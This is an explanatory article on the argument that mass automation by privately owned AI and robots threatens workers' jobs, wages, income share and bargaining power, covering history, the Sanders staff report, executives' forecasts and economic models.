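# Mass automation by privately owned AI and robots as an economic threat

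## The argument and the terms it uses

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did for pay. Economists and politicians have argued about its effect on workers since the early nineteenth century, when the machines were looms and spinning frames. Today the debate is about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which write, calculate, program and answer customers, and robots, which increasingly run on AI. Private companies own most of them. Some politicians and economists think the main economic danger of AI is that these companies, if nothing restrains them, will replace workers on a huge scale, and that a small group of owners will collect the income those workers used to earn.

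The argument has six premises:

1. AI systems and robots can do most paid tasks more cheaply than people can, or soon will.
2. Firms that are free to use them will use them.
3. New work will not absorb the people whom the machines replace.
4. The income that those people earned will pass to the owners of the machines.
5. Few people own such machines, directly or through shares, and this will stay so.
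6. Workers whom employers no longer need will lose their bargaining power.

The conclusion is that mass automation by privately owned machines is the central economic threat from AI.

Premises 1 to 3 imply mass joblessness. Premises 4 and 5 imply concentrated wealth, and they could hold even if everybody kept a job. Premise 6 explains why the result would be hard to undo, since a strike doesn't threaten a firm that can do without the strikers. Justifying the word "central" also requires a comparison with the other economic dangers of AI, which none of the six premises provides.

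*Without the right policies, automation risks the transfer of income from labour*, by Carys Roberts of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, gives figures for the premises about income and ownership. Jobs that machines could technically do paid £290 billion a year in wages, a third of all UK earnings in 2017, and the wealthiest tenth of households owned almost 70% of financial wealth. Roberts expected only part of the £290 billion to move away from labour, because firms automate only where the machine costs less than the worker, and some of the lost wages would be replaced by pay for people who build and maintain the machines or work in trades that grow as prices fall.

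### Tasks, jobs and shares of income

A task is one piece of work, such as checking an invoice. A job is the set of tasks that one person does for pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give the example of making a shirt, which involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, marketing, shipping and accounting. Either people or capital can do each of these tasks. Capital means machines, software, buildings and other assets that produce income for their owners.

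Displacement is workers' loss of jobs, hours or tasks to machines. A clerk whose software takes over the invoices loses a task but may keep the same job and hours. New tasks are kinds of human work that did not exist before a technology, and they can offset displacement. Computers replaced some office work, but they also created programming, database design and computer security. Augmentation is the use of a machine to make a worker more productive without replacing the worker. The same software can augment or displace, depending on whom it serves. An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of automated financial advice, which may reach people who could never have afforded a human adviser and so would not take clients from advisers.

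Artificial labour means AI systems and robots that do a worker's tasks but that a firm can build, own and multiply like capital.

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, including benefits. The capital share is the rest, which goes to owners. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics point out that a chief executive's pay counts as labour income just as a low-paid worker's does, so inequality among workers can grow even when the labour share is steady.

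### How a wage bill becomes an owner's income

A hypothetical payroll bureau has five clerks who each cost £30,000 a year. Its clients pay it £250,000 a year. It spends £60,000 on rent and supplies and £150,000 on the clerks, which leaves £40,000 for the owner. The firm's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) is £190,000, and 79% of that goes to labour.

The owner now rents an AI system for £30,000 a year, dismisses four clerks and keeps the fifth to check the output. The wage bill falls by £120,000. The software company gets £30,000 of this and pays some of it to its own staff. The owner gets the other £90,000, which raises the bureau's profit from £40,000 to £130,000. Labour's share of the bureau's value added falls to 19%.

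All this assumes that the clients keep paying £250,000. If rival bureaus rent the same system, one of them will cut its prices to win clients and the rest will have to follow. Suppose prices fall until the owner is back at £40,000. The clients then pay £160,000 for the same service and keep the other £90,000. Ricardo described the same sequence two centuries ago in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where the first user of a machine makes great profits until competition pushes the price down to the cost of production. The clients will spend their savings on something else, and part of that money will become other people's wages.

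But competition does not restore the old division of income inside the bureau. Labour's share of value added is now 43%, down from 79%, even though the owner is no richer than at the start. If only one company sold the software, it could raise its fee to nearly £120,000, all that the bureau saves in wages, leaving little gain for the bureau's owner or clients. Who benefits from the saved wages therefore depends on how many firms sell the machines as well as how many use them.

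### Unemployment, lower wages and a lower labour share

People who worry about automation often conflate unemployment, lower wages and a falling labour share. If nobody hires the four dismissed clerks, unemployment rises. If they find work that pays less, wages fall but unemployment does not rise. Roberts thought this a real possibility, with new jobs appearing mainly where people are cheaper than machines. The labour share can fall even when everyone has work and nobody takes a pay cut, if owners' incomes grow faster than wages.

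Past data give some reason to consider employment and labour's share of income separately. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, followed 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technical progress by total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. Industries with faster progress tended to lose employment relative to others, and labour's share of their value added fell. Job gains elsewhere offset the job losses, because customer industries hired more people and rising incomes increased spending throughout the economy. Gains elsewhere did not offset the fall in labour's share. Total factor productivity covers every kind of improvement, so the study cannot isolate the effect of automation, let alone AI. Its results still suggest that a good record on jobs is weak evidence against premise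 4.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where computers can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. A worker's wage in this model cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, but they stop growing while output keeps growing with computing power, so workers' share of income tends to zero.

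Mathew Lawrence, also at the British think tank IPPR, takes a similar position about the nearer future. In *Ownership and inequality in the robotic age*, he expects that automation without public intervention will increase inequality steeply but not cause mass joblessness. He can drop premise 3 and keep the rest of the argument except its most dramatic part.

### Two centuries of the same fear

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, after mechanical spinning and weaving had displaced many artisans. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, at first believed that machinery benefited every class. He reasoned that workers would earn the same wages and buy cheaper goods, and that the capital one trade no longer needed for wages would hire people in another. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had been wrong about the workers.

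Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 on wages for workers, who produce food and other necessities worth £15,000 a year, leaving him a £2,000 profit. One year he has half the workers build a machine instead. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500, so his capital and profit are intact. But after he takes his £2,000 profit out of the necessities, only £5,500 remains for wages, down from £13,000. Workers lose their jobs, and the capitalist has no reason to mind, since the machine will go on yielding his £2,000. Ricardo concluded that the workers' hostility to machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error".

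He did not want to discourage the use of machines. He wrote that his example supposed a sudden invention, whereas real ones arrive gradually, and that the savings from cheaper goods would in time employ as many people as before. Capital would also leave a country that held machinery back. He thought some demand for labour was safe in any case because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", an assumption that artificial labour puts in doubt.

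Other economists tried to narrow the cases in which machinery could hurt workers. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted that it could lower the general level of wages in only two cases. In the first, which was Ricardo's, building the machine takes labour away from making goods that workers consume. In the second, the machine uses up more of those goods than it produces. Karl Marx later took Ricardo's pessimism much further, but by the 1870s British economists had dropped the question because living standards were rising.

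It came back in the Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes popularised the term technological unemployment, which he defined as joblessness that arises because we find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it. He called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment", predicted that living standards in the leading countries would rise four- to eightfold in a century, and thought a fifteen-hour week might spread the remaining work. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that we will always find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it. Keynes hardly discusses in the essay who would own the machines. Computers and factory automation revived the debate in the 1950s and 1960s, with congressional hearings and a presidential commission in the United States, and it faded when American unemployment fell to 3.5%.

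*The Future of Employment*, by the Oxford academics Frey and Osborne (2013), was the best-known warning of the 2010s. It estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations, and put about 47% of US employment at risk. The estimate is closer to a measure of exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work a technology could do, than to a forecast of job losses, which is how many readers took it.

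The mass job losses predicted in that decade did not happen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article tracked 27 occupations that widely cited books and papers had named as vulnerable. Their combined employment grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than total US employment (6.6%). Telemarketing jobs did fall by 51% and computer programming jobs by 41%, but both had been shrinking fast before 2009, so recent AI is unlikely to be the main cause. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a brief, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), covering 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% on average in the half of occupations at higher risk and by 18% in the other half. The risk estimates therefore predicted fairly well which occupations would grow more slowly, though they were a poor guide to whether work would run out.

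Both records end before chatbots and AI agents entered offices. Fortune (2023) reported that Frey and Osborne had revisited their paper to ask whether they had underestimated the near-term effects.

### The lump of labour fallacy

Economists' standard reply is that these fears rest on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does leaves less for people. In the payroll example, the clients spend their £90,000 on other things, and somebody has to make those things. Food production employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, but the country did not end the century with mass unemployment because other industries grew. Work can also shift within a job, as when a lawyer whose software reviews documents spends more time on other legal work.

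The lump of labour fallacy is to assume that when a machine takes one job, there is one job fewer. Premise 3 does not require that assumption. Even if the amount of work grows indefinitely, machines may do most of it. Former farm workers moved into factory and office tasks that no tractor could perform. If artificial labour can do most tasks, it can presumably do most of the new ones too, and a firm can copy software faster than a person can retrain. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in every standard model of automation and growth, the labour share falls toward zero once automation is advanced enough. If machines can do everything people do and outnumber them, they earn more for their owners than people earn by working. The strength of premise 3 therefore depends heavily on how many tasks "most" covers in premise 1, which a century of farm statistics cannot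 settle.

### Where the positions part

The US senator Bernie Sanders, who has issued a report on the threat, accepts the whole argument. Economists who model it mostly ask when premise 4 follows from the first two, and the answer depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Those who expect most people to gain deny premise 3, because they think new tasks and higher spending will create enough work. They also dispute part of premise 4, on the grounds that competition passes gains on to customers.

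The left is divided over the argument. Critics whose main concern is control over work doubt premise 1, because they think that machines seldom replace whole jobs and that employers use them to monitor workers and make jobs less skilled. They share the worry about bargaining power in premise 6, but they think workers can lose that power while fully employed. Advocates of common ownership can accept the first four premises and reject the claim in the second half of premise 5 that ownership will stay narrow. Sceptics about robots deny premise 1 for physical work. People who fear some other economic effect of AI more can accept all six premises, because they object to calling this threat "central".

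## The political case that mass displacement is the central threat

In 2025 Bernie Sanders, who leads the minority members of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, told the committee's minority staff to find out what artificial labour could do to American workers. Their report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, made news that October with an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years. The political case does not depend on this estimate, which is its weakest part.

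The staff first argue that artificial labour could reshape the economy in less than a decade, whereas the agricultural revolution took thousands of years and the industrial revolution more than a century. Displaced workers would have little time to learn another trade, and there may be none left to learn. A factory worker can't retrain as a programmer if artificial labour takes the programming job too. Artificial labour could also fill the kinds of new jobs that employed earlier generations of displaced workers. This is the strongest form of premise 3, and it does not rest on the lump of labour fallacy.

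Sanders (2025) argued in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* that the world's richest people are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and robots because it will increase their wealth and power. He wants to bring manufacturing back to the United States but thinks new factories will do little for workers if robots fill the jobs. His staff add that the eight richest Americans own more than the bottom 59% of the population, and that all eight run or hold large stakes in technology companies at the centre of the AI boom.

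The staff also think workers have been losing out for decades. By their figures, since 1973 productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. *Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants faster automation, is the harshest reply. It fairly objects that the staff compare total profits with average wages. Part of the rise in total profits comes from growth in the number of workers, which doesn't raise average wages.

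The staff believe little stops firms from replacing people. They cite research that the US tax code favours spending on machines over workers, and note that the 2025 tax act expanded investment write-offs by $360 billion over ten years. ITIF answers that before the act, firms could already deduct wages in the year they paid them but generally could not do the same for equipment, which is a poor defence of the tax code since the act. The staff's remedies include a robot tax, worker-elected directors and a 32-hour week. According to Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*, Republicans have argued that heavy regulation of AI could give China an advantage.

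In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders asks about surveillance, war, the environment and whether humans will keep control of the planet, as well as about jobs. He does not say that the threat to jobs is the worst of these, so his claim that displacement is central makes most sense as a claim about the economy.

### What companies tell their investors

The staff's best evidence comes from companies that sell artificial labour. Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, showed investors a slide that listed the rise in drivers' wages since 2014 as part of "the problem". Its competitor Aurora promised to cut customers' driver costs by 24–40% and listed "no workers compensation" among the advantages. Artisan put up billboards in San Francisco telling companies to stop hiring humans. Mechanize, a startup, called its potential market "absurdly large", citing workers' total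 income.

Anthropic, a much bigger company, has since used a similar measure. *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh* (Scherer, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a filing that knowledge workers' output was worth more than $40 trillion worldwide in 2025. Scherer takes this to mean that Anthropic believes its technology could perform virtually all of that work. But the filing describes the near-term opportunity as making those workers more productive. It is also a sales pitch, so it shows what Anthropic hopes to sell without establishing that the technology can do the work.

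Statements from the buyers are more informative. UPS told investors that in the last quarter of 2024 it handled the same volume of parcels as a year earlier with three million fewer hours of work, and it credited technology and automation. JPMorgan Chase expected headcount in its operations team to fall by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%. Those figures imply about 39% more business per employee. With that productivity but no growth, the bank would need 28% fewer people, so growth would save almost two-thirds of the jobs that would otherwise be lost.

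Other examples are weaker. The staff's summary quotes UnitedHealth as expecting that AI would "direct over half of our calls", but the full sentence ends "to the best resource", so it describes routing calls. Amazon said it expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce, but also that it would need more people in other types of jobs. The staff set that statement beside 27,000 layoffs since 2022, though ChatGPT only came out at the end of that year. For most companies on their list, the staff show that the company cut jobs and was investing in AI, but not that one caused the other.

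### How the staff reached 97 million

The staff started from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. It had detailed task lists for 774 occupations, with 15,638 tasks in all, 11,905 of them core and the rest supplemental. The staff asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate how far technology, including robots and other machines as well as chatbots, could automate each task within ten years. The four possible ratings were no automation, automation with a human in the loop, partial automation and full automation.

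Core tasks counted twice as much as supplemental ones in each occupation's automation score. The staff turned the score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

They did not publish the points for each rating or the formula that turned scores into percentages, so any worked example has to assume them. Suppose the four ratings earn 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, and that the percentage of jobs lost equals the percentage of possible points. A hypothetical occupation of 100,000 payroll clerks might look like this:

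| Task | Kind | Rating | Points | Weight | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter hours worked | Core | Full | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Check records for errors | Core | Human in the loop | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Settle disputes about pay | Core | None | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| File documents | Supplemental | Full | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Train new clerks | Supplemental | Partial | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The clerks score 13 out of a possible 24 points, or 54%, so the method estimates a loss of about 54,000 jobs. The estimate depends heavily on how many points each level of automation gets. With the same ratings, the estimated loss would be 38% of the jobs if only full automation counted, and 75% if human-in-the-loop and partial automation counted as much as full automation.

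The staff's actual calculation gave 97 million displaced jobs, including 89% of fast food jobs, 64% of accountants' and 47% of truck drivers'. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *U.S. employment projected to be 174.6 million in 2033* (2024) gives total US employment in 2023 as 167.8 million, so the staff's figure is 58% of all jobs. The Bureau expected employment to grow by 4% over nearly the same decade.

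The staff also probably counted the same people twice. They estimate that 1.57 million home health aides (40%) and 0.97 million personal care aides (25%) would lose their jobs, which implies about 3.9 million people in each occupation. But O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends*, which also gives national figures, lists 3.96 million for the two occupations combined. The double count would add between 1.0 and 1.6 million to the total. That is a small part of 97 million, but the staff seem not to have checked two adjacent occupations against each other.

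### What the estimate leaves out

GPT-4.1 rated what technology could do, and the staff treated its ratings as predictions of what employers would do. A robot that can bathe a patient displaces nobody while it costs more than a home health aide. Even a cheap machine takes time to spread, because firms have to buy it, test it and reorganise around it. The calculation also holds demand fixed, although JPMorgan's forecast shows how much growth can matter, and it leaves out new tasks. All four omissions raise the estimate. The ratings themselves could be too high or too low, since they are a 2025 chatbot's predictions about the technology of 2035.

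The step from tasks to jobs is doubtful too. Fast Company's *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years* (2025) gives the example of a job that survives because a task taking up a tenth of the worker's time resists automation. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, similarly objects that automation more often changes a job than eliminates it. This is right about single jobs but less comforting about whole occupations. If software takes over half of what ten clerks do, each clerk still has work to do, but the employer may keep only five of them.

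The staff concede that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis has all the limitations of ChatGPT, and that it represents one possible future in which corporations push artificial labour aggressively. The 97 million figure is therefore a scenario. The subtitle, which says AI and automation "could destroy" nearly 100 million jobs, is much easier to remember than these caveats.

ITIF compares the staff's method to Frey and Osborne's. Employment in insurance underwriting, which ITIF says they rated most at risk, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, supposedly the safest occupation, fell by 8.9%. But these are only two of 702 occupations. In the OECD data, which are a fairer test, employment grew in higher-risk jobs too, but more slowly. ITIF also wrongly says that the staff ranked tasks by complexity, when they asked a chatbot to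 rate each task.

ITIF's point about scale is better, though it partly supports Sanders's case. About 6% of American workers lose their jobs every year through downsizing or closures, and ITIF uses this rate to argue that a Goldman Sachs estimate, equivalent to about 1% of the world's jobs a year, is small. The estimate by Sanders's staff works out at 9.7 million American jobs a year, or 5.8% of the total. Losses on that scale would nearly double the normal rate of job loss for a decade, and these workers could not count on similar jobs opening elsewhere.

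Some of the sharpest criticism came from the left. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, Muldowney (2025) liked many of the proposals but complained that the staff had consulted a chatbot and no workers, and had believed executives with an interest in making AI look powerful.

### What the executives predicted, and what they say now

The most quoted of those executives is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In May 2025, he said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the following month that a lot of jobs would go away. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said in 2024 that "probably none of us will have a job", and in 2025 that AI and robots would replace all jobs and make work optional.

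Musk means this as good news, because the machines would supply whatever goods and services people want. Sanders asks how people without an income would pay for housing or food. The two men agree on premises 1 to 3 but disagree about what follows. Musk also has a financial stake in the forecast. The Senate staff point out that he could become the first trillionaire if he succeeds in promoting a million Tesla robots and a million robotaxis.

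Altman has backed away from his warning. In May 2026 he said he had been "pretty wrong" and had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then (Rogelberg 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). He added that it might still happen. He changed his mind mainly about the pace. He never accepted premise 3, and had already said in 2025 that people would never run out of new things to do.

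Amodei repeated the 50% forecast in January 2026, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised, and said AI might be more capable than everyone within one or two years. In May he was more optimistic, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the other 10% and become ten times as productive. But that keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times as much output; if they want twice as much, the employer needs a fifth of the staff.

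By June he was gloomier again. Business Today's *We should do everything we can to prevent it* (2026) quotes him on "significant enduring job loss", which he thought might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains plans for unemployment at 5%, 10% and unprecedented levels. The company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, was much calmer a month later and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (2026).

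When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether he stood by the original forecast, he declined to give a new number but said "I'm still the same order of concern", according to telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions of*. In September Anthropic published three scenarios instead of a single forecast. In the middle one, AI does half of all knowledge work by 2030, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* reports that in December Amodei said risks to employment could slow the introduction of AI in the United States.

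These men know more than most about what their laboratories are developing, but they don't obviously know more about how quickly other companies, such as insurers, will reorganise their work around it. Their financial interests are also hard to correct for, because warning of mass replacement advertises the product, while reassuring people about jobs may calm regulators. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when their chiefs softened their tone in May.

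### When nobody needs your work

The political case differs most from an ordinary forecast of unemployment in Premise 6, which concerns bargaining power. When dockers who operate cranes go on strike, the port stops and its owner loses money every day. If the cranes run themselves, the port can keep operating and the dockers lose that power. American port workers' unions have used it while they still have it to negotiate contracts with protections against replacement by machines. Most workers start from a weaker position. Union membership fell from over 34% of American workers in 1945 to 9% in 2024, a decline that began long before AI could have contributed much to it.

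The argument applies to governments as well as employers. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* describes work as most people's "primary bargaining chip" and warns that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could change how citizens take part in society. The payment would cover their bills, but without jobs they couldn't withhold their labor if the government cut it.

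L Rudolf L argued this more fully in a 2024 essay on capital after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do). Today a rich person who wants something difficult done has to find talented people and persuade them to do it. Once AI can replace those people, the rich person can buy the result directly. Those who already own capital can then keep their lead, and people without it lose their main way of catching up, which is being good at something. States also lose a reason to look after their citizens, because they no longer need them to be productive.

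In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the political effects of mass displacement to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich countries to be badly governed. A government funded by taxes on workers has reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. It has less reason to do so if its revenue comes from oil, and the same might be true of revenue from AI.

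One objection is that people can vote without working. Pensioners do not work, and few politicians dare to cut their pensions. ITIF similarly questions equating the public interest with workers' interests, since the public includes children, students and retirees. But all these groups live in countries that still need most adults to work, so their treatment is weak evidence about a country that doesn't. Norway is a better counterexample because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. If Norway is the right comparison, citizens could keep their influence after their work loses its value, provided that strong institutions and a public claim on the revenue are in place beforehand.

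Scherer, who doubts premise 1, argues in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that companies already use the threat of replacement to push workers into accepting lower pay and harder work, whether or not the technology could replace them. If so, politicians who repeat the industry's forecasts may weaken the leverage of the workers they want to protect.

Partial automation could also increase some workers' bargaining power. If AI does 90% of a job and the remaining 10% is essential, a strike by the few people who still do that part would stop far more output than before. This would do little to help colleagues the firm had already dismissed.

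## How income from capital could stop depending on workers

Whether owners can do without workers depends on how easily machines can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. If they use 5% more, it is about 0.5. More capital lowers labour's share of national income when the elasticity is above 1 and raises it when the elasticity is below 1.

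### The labour share formula

A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output for any amounts of capital and labour. This is a common one:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of the work machines do. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), so it is 1.5 when r is 1/3 and 0.5 when r is −1.

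If firms compete for workers, the wage equals the extra output that one more worker produces, which here is (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1 − r). Multiplying this by L gives total wages, and dividing by Y gives the labour share:

Labour share = (1 − a)L^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and a is 0.4. Output is then 1, the wage is 0.60 and the labour share is 60%, whatever the elasticity. The table shows what happens when capital grows tenfold, when a rises to 0.8, and when both happen.

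| Capital | a | Elasticity | Output | Wage | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Any | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.12 | 1.28 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.46 | 0.10 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.8 | Any | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.12 | 0.74 | 6.38 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.57 | 2.55 | 1.02 | 71% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.5, a tenfold increase in capital cuts labour's share of output from 60% to 41%, but the wage more than doubles because output triples. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same increase raises labour's share to 94% and cuts the owners' income to a quarter of what it was. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) compares capital owners in this second case to people who own all the oases in a desert. If they all dig more wells, the price of water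 falls faster than the quantity rises, and their combined income drops.

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcast host, think that capital has not easily replaced labour in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this to be true in the United States. If so, rich people who built up capital were mostly raising other people's wages.

Such estimates measure how firms respond to prices with the technology they have. Automation changes the technology, and a rise in a from 0.4 to 0.8 is a simple way to represent this. If capital stays at 1, the wage falls from 0.60 to 0.20. Output doesn't change, so the owners gain exactly what the workers lose. With an elasticity of 1.5, capital has to grow roughly sevenfold to bring the wage back to 0.60. If it grows tenfold, the wage reaches 0.74, but workers' share of income falls to 10%. Workers are therefore worst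 off when automation is fast and investment is slow. New tasks for people would push a back down.

The fall to 0.20 is too pessimistic in one respect, because under the formula every firm must use the new method. If firms could keep using the old method alongside it, the wage would fall only to about 0.45 and output would rise by 13%.

### When a machine can do everything a worker does

As machines become perfect substitutes for workers, r approaches 1 and the formula becomes simple addition: Y = aK + (1 − a)L. Extra capital then no longer raises wages, because adding machines doesn't make workers more productive.

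The machine's cost also caps the wage. If a firm can rent a machine for £20,000 a year that does everything a certain worker does, it will not pay the worker more than £20,000. If the rent falls to £5,000, so does the most the firm will pay. The cap depends on the machine's rent, not on how much it produces, so wages can stay high even if the machines are very productive, as long as they are scarce and competition between firms keeps the rent high.

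Restrepo applies this cap to a whole economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy production and logistics are plausibly bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts are plausibly supplementary. Computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If some of it depended on people alone, their limited number would hold back the rest of the economy, and firms would profit from moving computing power there. People may still be the only ones doing some supplementary work, but they can't earn more than the cap, because firms would then automate that work too.

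In this model, labour's share of income is at most the workers' share of total computing power, counting each worker as the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at 10^21. By those figures, three billion workers have between three thousand and three million times as much computing power as the machines, whose total would have to double between 12 and 22 times to match them. This estimate is very rough, since software needs far less computing than a brain for many tasks, but it shows that the limit could be far off even after somebody invents the necessary AI.

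Restrepo argues that average wages nevertheless don't fall. If a small part of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old production methods, those workers would produce as much as they did before. If workers outside the zone earned less than that, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources as well as it can.

The argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People who produce in the old ways also need land and energy, and data centres may outbid them for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the risk is limited, because AI would help expand the supply of energy and other resources. Even without that help, he points out, total income from everything except computing would still rise. But part of that total is rent, which goes to landowners, so people who own nothing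 but their labour could still be worse off.

Individual workers can lose in any case. If computing power is scarce when AI learns a task, firms automate it gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful, firms automate the task at once, and if it was the last task that only a certain group of workers could do, their pay drops suddenly to the cap.

### When automation pays for itself

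Workers finance part of the investment in machines through pension funds and bank deposits, so automation that cuts wages also cuts one source of funding for more machines. Sachs and Kotlikoff showed in 2012 that displacing workers could weaken investment in this way, which would slow automation.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without any of the workers' savings. They add up what people save out of income from capital and from artificial labour, then subtract the investment needed to maintain the machines and software and to automate the next set of tasks. If the result is zero or more, the economy has reached what they call breakaway.

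The table gives an invented example in which people save 40% of income from capital and artificial labour and 10% of wages.

| | Before breakaway | After breakaway | After breakaway, with lower output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Income from artificial labour | 10 | 30 | 33 |
| Saving out of capital and artificial labour | 16 | 24 | 24 |
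| Investment that automation needs | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Surplus | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Saving out of wages | 6 | 4 | 3 |

In the first column, automation needs at least 4 of the 6 that workers save, so automation would run short of money if wages collapsed at this stage. In the second column, enough income has moved from wages to artificial labour for automation to finance itself. The third column illustrates a surprising result from the paper, that automation can help bring about breakaway even while it lowers output. The economy has shrunk in this column, but owners' income has risen from 40 to 60, so they may be happy to continue.

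An economy can reach breakaway while it still needs people for many tasks, so breakaway doesn't by itself take away workers' power to strike. It also doesn't require a small class of owners, because the model sorts saving by the kind of income it comes from, and the returns on a nurse's pension fund count as income from capital.

In this model, adding artificial labour always reduces the human share of output, but it doesn't always reduce total wages, because it also makes the economy bigger, which raises the demand for human work. Edhan and Hellman show that wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. If that share is 30%, the threshold is 3.3. Below that threshold, the investment that makes owners independent of workers' savings also raises workers' pay.

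Their result on jobs implies that average pay among employed people could look healthy while total labour income was disappearing. They treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that a person keeps it until machines can do all of them. If all jobs had five core tasks and machines could do 90% of tasks, people would still fill 41% of jobs. At 99% of tasks, they would fill only 5%. Near full automation, the spread of automation alone shrinks the number of jobs and total labour income at the same rate, so average pay in the remaining jobs doesn't fall. It can even rise, because AI makes the remaining workers more productive.

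All of this is theory. Edhan and Hellman do not estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway. They also hold saving rates fixed, although people who expected to lose their jobs might well save more.

### Why the largest fortunes could pull away

Whether a higher capital share makes a few owners richer than the rest depends on who saves most and who earns the best returns. In a model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), automation raises the return on wealth relative to the return savers need to keep saving. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, describes their account of top wealth as a random growth process. Some fortunes happen to compound faster or for longer than others, and a higher return widens the gap between them and the rest.

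Wossnig simulated an automating economy in which some households persistently earn better returns than others. Without redistributive taxes, the richest 1% held about 24% of wealth, close to the actual figure in rich countries, as he intended. He also simulated a country that uses AI owned by foreign companies. The profits leave the country as licence fees, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of its capital. The "owners" in premise 4 may therefore be abroad, where the country's government can't easily tax them.

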